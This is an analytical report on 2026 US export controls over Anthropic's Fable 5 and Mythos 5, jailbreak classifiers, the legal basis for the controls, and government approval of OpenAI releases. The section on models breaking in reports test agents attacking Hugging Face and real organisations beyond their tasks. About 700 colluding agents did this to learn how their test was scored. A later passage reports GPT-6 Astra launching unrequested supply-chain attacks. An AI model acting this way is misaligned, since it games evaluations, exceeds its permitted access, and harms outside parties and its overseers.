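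An administration official also told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they had not reached Mythos's level. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's tests, in which GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated attack on a company network as Mythos Preview, though less often. The evidence available in June supports Anthropic on the particular finding, but it does not show that the safeguards would have held against a better attempt. After AISI's early progress, officials could reasonably worry that they would not.

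### Mythos 5 returns to a list of approved users

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The next day, at the Commerce Department, they met officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic and many security experts considered impossible.

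By Thursday, Politico was reporting a more practical approach, in which the two sides would develop a way to judge when a jailbreak is seriously dangerous. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei kept a lower profile to reduce friction. The article's sources said officials had promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with the security concerns.

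On Friday 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to his letter. Anthropic described them as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". About 200 firms had previously had access to Mythos. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the main terms, which allowed foreign employees of the listed organisations and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use the model. Lutnick could change the list "at any time", and everyone else still needed a licence.

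Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. The government knew who would be using Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so Fable 5 depended much more on its classifiers. The new terms also largely departed from the idea behind the original directive. Anthropic was supplying Mythos 5 only to approved organisations, so a foreign engineer at an approved company could now use it, while an American at a company off the list could not.

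Fable 5 stayed offline while the Pentagon and the NSA considered it. A source told Axios on 27 June that other agencies had already decided it could safely return.

### The terms for lifting the controls

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on Tuesday 30 June. He said the Bureau of Industry and Security had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "now" suggests that Anthropic's changes had reduced the risk, but Lutnick did not say how the bureau had measured it. The administration was still worried about advanced AI, and CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons on the same day.

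*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments from Lutnick's letter, which Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Reuters journalists Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman quote another clause, in which the department reserves the right to consider a new licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or, even if it keeps them, "should circumstances change".

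Anthropic's post said the company would give selected government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It would also tell officials about significant jailbreaks, send them its threat reports before publication and join the vulnerability clearinghouse that the executive order had created. It promised staff and computing power for joint research and said it would help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

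Some of this continued existing work, since Anthropic had let the government test its models for nearly two years. But the promises covered more than Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the Commerce Department had just shown what it could do if dissatisfied. After the settlement, declining the executive order's voluntary framework would have been riskier for Anthropic than the order's text suggests.

### What the new classifier does, and what Anthropic did not measure

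Anthropic also trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think so highly of the old safeguards, it is harder to explain the directive as a response to weak ones.

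Anthropic does not say how many attempts the 99% figure is based on, how much the testers varied their wording or whether they were trying to defeat the new classifier. A filter that does very well against the technique it was trained to stop can do much worse against a slightly different one. Even if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless Anthropic's monitoring caught them first.

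Anthropic has not said how often the new classifier blocks harmless requests, which is the most important missing number. It admits only that the classifier flags more of them during routine coding and debugging. The launch figure of under 5% of sessions does not provide this rate, because it describes the old classifiers and counts justified and mistaken blocks together.

A hypothetical example shows why the rate matters. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 coding sessions involve an attempt to misuse the model, and the classifier blocks 99 of them. If it also blocks 1% of the other 99,900, it interrupts 999 legitimate sessions, about ten for every attempt it stops. At 5%, it interrupts 4,995, about 50 for every attempt it stops. Anthropic's figure of over 99% is compatible with either rate.

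Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the vulnerability and that "any attempt would only weaken the model for defense". Anthropic did find a way to block the technique, but the block also hindered people with legitimate work, as she had expected.

The benefit is also uncertain, because Opus 4.8 takes over the requests that the classifier blocks. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can identify the same flaws that Amazon's researchers found with Fable 5. If the bypass allowed nothing more, blocking it did little for security. The new classifier is much more valuable if the bypass could also have unlocked abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, which officials feared and Anthropic denied.

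Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to rate jailbreaks, and proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their system would score each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to obtain. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. But the technique was simple, and the press had described it by mid-June, so it would probably score high on the last. The proposal has no rule for weighing the four scores, so the government and Anthropic could have used it in June and still disagreed.

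Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 18 days under the controls. Subscribers on most paid plans could spend up to half of their weekly usage allowance on it until 7 July, and then had to buy credits to keep using it. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Lutnick had removed the licence requirement for both models, but Anthropic was still working out with the government when its remaining American and foreign partners would get access.

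## Whether export-control law can reach a model used over the internet

Anthropic did not challenge the June directive in court. It chose to work with the government instead, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. The Commerce Department therefore never had to defend its new reading of the law against Anthropic. The department had long controlled chips, software and technical documents, but it had not previously treated a customer's use of a hosted model as an export.

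### The two powers Lutnick cited

BIS applies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 through the Export Administration Regulations. In the days after 12 June, outsiders had to guess which parts of the act or regulations Lutnick had used. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed to a power over exports that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. BIS had used that power fairly regularly in private letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China.

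The guess was wrong. Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited two other provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 Act, authorises controls on emerging technologies, including interim controls. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence by letter when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

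Neither provision fits the order well. The military-intelligence rule applies to a list of countries, but Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals of every country, including close allies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the rule "without precedent", although the firm accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies.

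The emerging-technology power has no such list of countries, but it may require more procedure. In a letter of 18 June, four House members asked Lutnick whether the department had completed the interagency and public-notice process that, on their reading, the Act requires before officials identify a technology as emerging (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler said in July that letters to single companies need no sign-off from other departments. That explains how BIS normally uses such letters, but not how the models came to count as an emerging technology. Lutnick needed the geographic reach of the emerging-technology power and the speed of the other provision, and it is doubtful that he could combine them by citing both provisions.

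Earlier letters raised fewer questions. Mondaq reports that BIS wrote to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025 about exporting some of its products to China. A chip is clearly an item, and shipping one to China is clearly an export, but lawyers can dispute both points when the product is a hosted model.

### The weights, the answers and the service

Export-control law applies to commodities, software and technology. The 2018 Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the definition in the regulations has "required" instead of "necessary". Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not name any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. The regulations include the word "models" in their definition of technology, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and did not refer to AI.

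BIS could partly fix this. Mayer Brown suggests that it publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category in its classification system, once it has worked out which technical features make a model a concern. Other developers would then know where the threshold lay, but still not whether a customer who uses a model counts as having received it.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might want to control: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model. Export-control law fits the weights best, because sending the file abroad is much like sending blueprints. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers the company might need to fix the safeguards.

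The government's best argument concerns the model's answers, which do reach customers. Export-control regulations already cover some equipment and software for cyber attacks. If a model explains how to build or use such a tool, its answer may itself be controlled technology, and the developer has plainly released it to the person who asked.

However, this argument covers only dangerous answers, whereas Lutnick's order also blocked harmless requests, such as summarising a contract. Harvard Law Review adds that he named the models rather than any kind of output, and that an answer nobody has asked for yet is at most potential access to technology. To justify a complete ban on this ground, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak for any narrower measure to work. The two sides disagreed about that in June.

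The order restricted access to the model. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that officials increasingly regard access to an advanced model as a strategically significant transfer in itself. Their view has some merit, because a spy agency with a reliable account can do much of what it could do with a copy of the model, at least until the developer closes the account. This explains why the government would want power over access, but it doesn't show that Congress has granted that power.

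BIS's own guidance is a serious obstacle for the government. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software on someone else's servers is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review therefore considers it "a considerable stretch" to call a prompt and its reply a release of the model.

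According to the same essay, the department will probably respond by pointing to distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and using the answers to train a copy. Anthropic has itself accused foreign developers, including China's DeepSeek, of extracting Claude's abilities this way. The department could argue that if enough answers can reproduce a model, giving access to it amounts to slowly releasing the model itself.

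Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation also requires many queries. A few hundred will not reproduce a frontier model, so the distillation argument supports limits on bulk use much better than a ban on every foreign user.

The case against control also has a weak point. BIS's old opinions exempt hosted software from control only when no technology or source code is transferred. An accounting program easily meets that condition, but a coding model routinely gives users source code and technical advice. The opinions are therefore good authority on access to a model but much weaker authority on its answers. BIS can also change its advice, though a private letter to one company is an odd way to reverse a position that a whole industry relies on.

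Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might also rely on an exception for software that is already widely disseminated. That is hard to reconcile with the company's better argument, that Fable 5's customers never received the model. If that is right, Anthropic had not disseminated it either.

### A Canadian engineer in California

Suppose a Canadian citizen works in San Jose on a temporary visa, and her employer pays for Fable 5. She pastes in 500 lines of the company's code and asks the model to review them. The model, which runs in a data centre in Oregon, sends back a list of four flaws and a repaired version of the code.

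| Possible export | Does it reach her? | Legal result |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | No, they stay in Oregon | No export |
| The answer | Yes, as text and source code | A deemed export to Canada only if the content is itself controlled, which is unlikely for a routine repair |
| Access to the model | She can use the model but cannot see its weights or code | No export under BIS's older guidance; a deemed export to Canada under the June directive |

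Under the department's theory, Anthropic has exported Fable 5 to Canada, even though nothing has left the United States. The military-intelligence rule does not list Canada, so for this engineer the department would have to rely mainly on its power over emerging technology.

Small changes in the facts could greatly affect the legal analysis. If the engineer were a permanent resident, there would be no deemed export under any legal theory. If she asked the same question from Toronto, the department would have to argue that Anthropic had sent the model abroad, even though only a reply had crossed the border. If she worked for Anthropic and could open the model's weights file, giving her that access would probably count as a release. If the answer contained a working exploit for another company's software, the department would have a much stronger case about the answer itself.

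A foreign employee may use a controlled model without knowing it. Greenberg Traurig warned that an employer might give foreign staff access without anyone logging in to Claude, because internal tools and automated agents can pass an employee's request to the model. Companies therefore have to prepare for the department's theory even if a court might reject it. Mondaq reported that Anthropic changed its privacy policy after the directive to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality.

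### The free-speech objection

In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it as source code and in a paper. American law then treated strong encryption as a military item, so he needed an export licence. He sued the State Department, arguing that the requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that stops people from speaking until the government approves.

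A federal district court agreed that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered his software. Mark and Scher (2025) explain in *Governing AI R&D* that the appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, because it gives instructions to a machine rather than ideas to a person. The government gave up the case before it reached the Supreme Court, and the case left no binding precedent.

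An opponent of the June directive could argue that a model's answers are also text that people read, learn from and publish. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects what people write with the help of a language model, but they doubt that it protects the weights. They expect courts to treat limits on API access as an administrative restraint, which the government may impose if the licensing system gives developers enough procedural protection.

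The government can reply that it was restricting a tool because of what the tool does, regardless of the ideas its users wanted to express. That argument would be stronger if the June order had covered only hacking, but the order also stopped people from using Fable 5 to write essays, and it applied "until further notice". News Times reported that Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence, but a developer also needs to know what it must show to get one.

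Comparing models to object code supports Anthropic's argument under the export-control regulations, because it suggests that letting a foreigner use a model in the United States is not a deemed export. But the comparison also suggests that the model itself is not speech, which weakens Anthropic's First Amendment argument.

Another speech argument relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most American sanctions. Its Berman Amendment bars the government from using the statute to control "informational materials", and a customer that sued over the directive claims that the models and their answers qualify. The government can answer that Lutnick invoked the 2018 Act, which has no equivalent limit.

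The argument would matter more if officials switched to sanctions law. They might be tempted to, because the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services and export-control regulations do not. Harvard Law Review considers that legal basis even weaker, partly because of the Berman Amendment.

### Getting a court to decide

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the US government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Legion asked the judge to cancel the directive, arguing that the department had gone beyond what the 2018 Act, the sanctions statute and the Administrative Procedure Act allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer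 Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

Challenges to federal agencies usually rest on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn poorly reasoned decisions. But the 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from that kind of review. A challenger can still claim that the department violated the Constitution or plainly went beyond what Congress allowed, though those claims are harder to win. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess officials on national security. Legion's best answer is that the meaning of "export" is a question of law, which a judge can decide without weighing intelligence about China.

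Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which gave the government another defence, that the case was moot because there was nothing left for the judge to fix. The D.C. Circuit (2007), the federal appeal court in Washington, dismissed an exporter's appeal as moot after the State Department stopped automatically refusing its licence applications. The court also vacated the lower court's judgment, which left the exporter with no ruling to use later. Government lawyers made a similar argument in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), a Texas case about files for 3-D printed guns, after the State Department had stopped regulating the files' export.

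Both cases involved arms-export rules, and in the 2007 case the exporter agreed that the government's change of policy had resolved the immediate problem. Legion could argue that its problem remained, because Lutnick had reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back. In July Kessler told Congress that his bureau still had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if developers did not follow the executive order's process, S&P Global reported. If withdrawing an order ends every challenge, the department can shut down a model for a few weeks at a time without ever having to defend its legal theory in court.

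### Whether Congress has to act first

Under the major questions doctrine, US courts expect clear words from Congress before an agency claims a new power of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher argued in 2025, before the directive, that the doctrine would require new legislation for a government approval system for AI models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) makes the related argument that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test and perhaps license AI models.

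The government can reply that Congress gave the department power over emerging technologies because it could not list them all in advance, so it did not need to mention language models in 2018. Harvard Law Review also notes that Congress appears to have accepted the deemed-export rule by leaving it in place. This is a good argument for treating the weights as a controlled technology, but a weaker one for controlling access, because power over new kinds of technology does not change what counts as exporting one.

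Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both find support for that view in the Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House passed in January 2026 to let BIS regulate remote use of controlled technology. They reason that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to clarify existing law, and one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

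Even with authority over access, the department would have to decide which models to control. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two possible tests. Officials could control only models that let an adversary do something existing tools do not, or they could control any model with a sensitive capability. The dispute over Amazon's finding was largely about this choice, because Anthropic's defence was that other models could find the same flaws.

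Hoefer thinks agencies will drift towards the broader test because it is easier to apply. The narrower test requires officials to have up-to-date knowledge of what every rival model can do. There is also a serious argument for the broader test, since nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. The phrase "unacceptable risk" in the regulations is vague enough to allow either test.

Making a public rule would force the department to choose a test and explain it. It would also take time, and Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives an export lawyer's argument that if a jailbreak might put dangerous skills in foreign hands, officials should stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. That is a good reason for an emergency order lasting a few days but a poor one for an open-ended order, because the department could use the extra time to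 publish a standard. Kessler told the House in July that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

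## Release by government approval, June to September 2026

While Anthropic's two models were still offline, officials also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. They issued no legal order this time, and OpenAI agreed.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. In a memo the next day he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to the technology news site The Information. The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company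 to restrict a model before its launch. In April, officials had objected only to giving more users access to a model that Anthropic's partners already had.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also called Altman, even though OpenAI had already shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials.

The preview began on 26 June with about 20 customers, none of whom OpenAI named, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described them as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". This is milder than Altman's memo, since officials who receive a list can object to a customer, but if they must approve each one, no customer can start until they agree. The memo is probably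 more accurate, because Altman wrote it for the staff who had to run the preview.

OpenAI judged that Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, fell short of "Critical", the level above "High" in its Preparedness Framework. In tests on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source code behind Google's Chrome browser, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but it did not assemble a complete working exploit by itself. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, it did about as well as Mythos Preview while writing a third as much text. These results, reported by OpenAI itself, help explain the officials' concern, because OpenAI was planning to sell Sol to anyone, whereas Anthropic had never put Mythos Preview on general sale.

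OpenAI's case for a wide release rested on its safeguards. Classifiers checked Sol's answers as the model wrote them. If a classifier flagged an answer in a higher-risk case, the system could pause while a larger model read the whole conversation and decided whether to withhold the answer. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 chip-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for about a month. The company warned that the safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work and wanted to use the preview to find out how often.

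On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, and Axios published the story on 8 July. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the weeks before, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

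The preview lasted 13 days, which was long enough to try out the safeguards but gave the partners little time to find and repair flaws in their own software. Officials had not published criteria for clearing the model. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives pointed out in a briefing on the day the preview began that officials had also not finished the voluntary framework the executive order called for. The government was using the order's main idea, early access for trusted partners, before it had written the procedure.

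### The clearinghouse opens

The White House launched the clearinghouse for software flaws, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the order's deadline. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, through its cyber agency CISA, share responsibility for it.

Anyone can report a flaw, anonymously if they prefer, through VINCE, a web platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. VINCE passes the report to Gold Eagle, where staff assess it and decide how urgent it is. The flaw and the suggested fix later appear publicly on VINCE, according to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. A senior official told reporters that engineers from industry and government would "triage, prioritize and fix" the flaws together. The White House would not say which companies were taking part,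 Gold (2026) reports for CNN in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*.

Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but cannot order companies to make them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Companies also had reason to be careful about sharing information on cyber threats. A 2015 law protects those that do, but Congress had authorised its main protections only until 30 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*.

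The White House (2026) promised repairs "at a speed and scale never seen before" and said that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws, but it gave no figures. A month later, experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the promises overblown, though they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That more modest benefit is plausible, since maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle and may gain more from a reliable ranking than from another source of reports.

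### Who chooses the first users

In the week of the launch, CNBC reported that the administration had begun dictating which companies could use the newest models before their general release. The story, reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic had previously chosen its own partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. One of CNBC's sources said that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future rollouts.

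A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases. The official said that testing and meetings were voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

CNBC also reported, citing an unnamed person, that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of choosing the companies. This is doubtful because section 2 of the order set up the clearinghouse, while under section 3 developers and officials choose the partners together. National Law Review's summary says the launch of Gold Eagle left the section 3 process unchanged.

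The broader claim is more credible because it matches both Altman's memo and the list of approved organisations that Lutnick attached to his letter about Mythos 5. The official's denial is hard to reconcile with either document. An official who removes a name from a partner list changes the scope of the release, unless the company is free to ignore the decision.

### A framework that officials would not publish

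The administration finished the voluntary framework around its 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 August, White House staff went through the final version with invited companies and said they would not publish it.

The order had classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework, so many people had expected to read it. A White House official told Axios that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials also told the companies to expect a public event about the framework later in August, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. The White House had still not released the text by 10 September, according to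 CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people briefed on the meetings who spoke to Axios.

| Question | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which models it covers | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | What counts as "state of the art" or as a national security risk |
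| Threshold | Classified; officials share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Which skills count and how much evidence officials need |
| Length of review | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | What starts the clock, whether officials can extend it and what happens when it runs out |
| Who reviews | Officials from several offices, with secure storage and detailed access logs | Who decides if those offices disagree |
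| Who gets early access | Developers and officials choose partners together | The criteria, and whether foreign governments qualify |
| Appeal | The order creates no rights that a developer can enforce in court | Whether a developer gets written reasons or can ask another office to reconsider |

If Axios' sources described the definition accurately, it may cover more than the order's threshold, which concerns only hacking, because "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons. The definition also depends on what other developers have built, so a model that was state of the art in August might not be a year later, although it would be just as useful to an attacker. A developer would struggle to predict whether its next model will be covered, because it doesn't know what its rivals are about to release.

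Companies that officials had not invited knew even less, and Semafor reported concern in the industry that these companies would stay out of a review they did not understand. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the briefings. This exclusion mattered less for models the developers had already published, because the framework covers only closed models and explicitly places no restriction on open ones after release.

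*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) shows that the government could have told companies much more without revealing its tests. For decades, American export rules have stated publicly how strong an encryption product or how fast a computer must be before its maker needs a licence, while the government has kept its own assessment methods secret. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, wanted similar public criteria for AI models. She also noted a report that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration had told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments. Because the framework was also secret, outsiders had little way to learn how a review had gone.

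### When the models themselves broke in

The June and July restrictions addressed the risk of people misusing a model. Over the summer, developers disclosed that AI agents being tested had entered outside computer systems that were not part of the tests.

In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how their test was scored, rather than to copy the answers.

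On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic announced a fourth incident in September. OpenAI reported two more security breaches within hours of the White House meeting on 4 August, according to Semafor.

These cases are weak evidence about what a model does for an ordinary customer, because the developers had set up unusual conditions and, in the Hugging Face case, had reduced the safeguards. They are much stronger evidence that a developer can lose control of a capable agent on its own premises. Limiting access to approved customers or checking users' nationality does not address that danger.

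The framework also does little to prevent hacking by models still in development. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, according to Axios, which makes sense because test results from an early version may not apply to the final product. But a developer may run a model for months before then, and an agent could break into another organisation's systems during that time. Preventing this would take stricter isolation of the test machines, quick reporting to the authorities and someone with the right to inspect a developer's internal work.

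### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" level

OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the Critical level for cyber security. It paused internal work on Astra where that work did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level, seven months after it first treated a new model as High.

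OpenAI then released one model with different degrees of access. A small group of testers could use its full hacking capabilities. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access with lighter restrictions through Daybreak. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The rollout began on 3 September with a limited number of organisations, and OpenAI said that paying ChatGPT users and business customers would follow in the following days.

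OpenAI therefore planned to sell a Critical model to the public about as quickly as it had sold Sol, which it had rated below Critical. This is reasonable if the public version reliably refuses dangerous requests. The dispute over Fable 5 had also been about whether a developer can sell a highly skilled model widely while keeping ordinary users away from its most dangerous skills. Critical is OpenAI's own label, and the government's threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how the two compare.

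Before the release, Britain's AISI tested a version of Astra in a simulated environment with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. It looked at whether the model would carry out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will later install) without being asked to, and against targets outside its task. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported on 28 September.

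The rate was more than four times as high for the newer model, but it depends on both how often a model starts an attack without instructions and whether it is skilled enough to finish. Sol may have started fewer attacks or failed at more of those it started. The distinction matters because better training might reduce a model's tendency to go beyond its task, while its skill would remain. The result also does not show how often the public version would behave this way, since OpenAI sells that version with the classifiers on.

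### Is this a licensing system?

In June, critics began calling the arrangement de facto licensing, meaning that developers needed the government's approval in practice although no law required it. On the day the Sol preview began, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described an involuntary licensing regime in which nobody knew what a company had to do to get a licence. It argued that even the administration did not seem to know which safety standards would make it comfortable with the release of a model as capable as Mythos.

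The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the argument at greater length. It concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did. The Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline on 12 June. Two weeks later OpenAI accepted a request to limit its own model, and it released the model widely only after officials had given what Axios called a "green light". Officials then wrote secret rules for future models. In the think tank's view, the controls on Anthropic worked as a threat to every other developer.

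People who disagree about most AI policy share this conclusion. The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that wants Congress to regulate frontier models. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who told Semafor that officials were building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", opposes heavy regulation. (The Lawfare article from October does not add another voice, because Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress piece.)

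The administration's defenders can point to the order's disclaimer of any mandatory licence and the White House's statement that companies decide when and how to release their models. De Mooy agrees that the government has no statutory power to make developers hand over models under the framework, unless it invokes the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

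The other defence is that the danger is real, which many critics accept. De Mooy calls a security review before release "reasonable in principle", since governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses. The Center for American Progress says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. AISI's tests and the summer's break-ins are further evidence of the danger.

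The two defences are hard to reconcile. If a model is so dangerous that officials must be able to stop its release, a process that any developer can decline will not protect the public from a reckless developer. If officials would use export controls to stop that developer anyway, the process is not really voluntary. Anthropic's argument with officials on 12 June was the closest any developer came to refusing in 2026, and it ended with the directive.

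"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of how Sol and Mythos 5 reached their first customers in June, though it makes the system sound better than it was. An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the requirements, gets a decision and can usually appeal. It is harder to say whether the term still fitted in September, because outsiders could not easily tell whether a company followed the secret framework freely or because it feared the consequences of refusing.

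Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* doubts that companies take part mainly out of fear. It argues that the largest developers benefit because they help write the rules and can present themselves as the government's trusted partners while smaller rivals struggle to catch up. The law firm A&O Shearman was already advising companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of selection. The essay also notes that the order sets no limit on the partner stage, so officials and a developer could keep a model restricted to a small group indefinitely. This had not happened with Sol, which reached the public in under two weeks. The risk is greater when the developer also prefers to keep a model private, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

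### What Congress proposed

Several bills would change who has power over AI models. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House had already passed, would give BIS the authority over remote access that the June directive may have lacked. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would have civilian officials lead oversight. Its co-sponsor, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, argued that oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus", according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). She had earlier complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest model.

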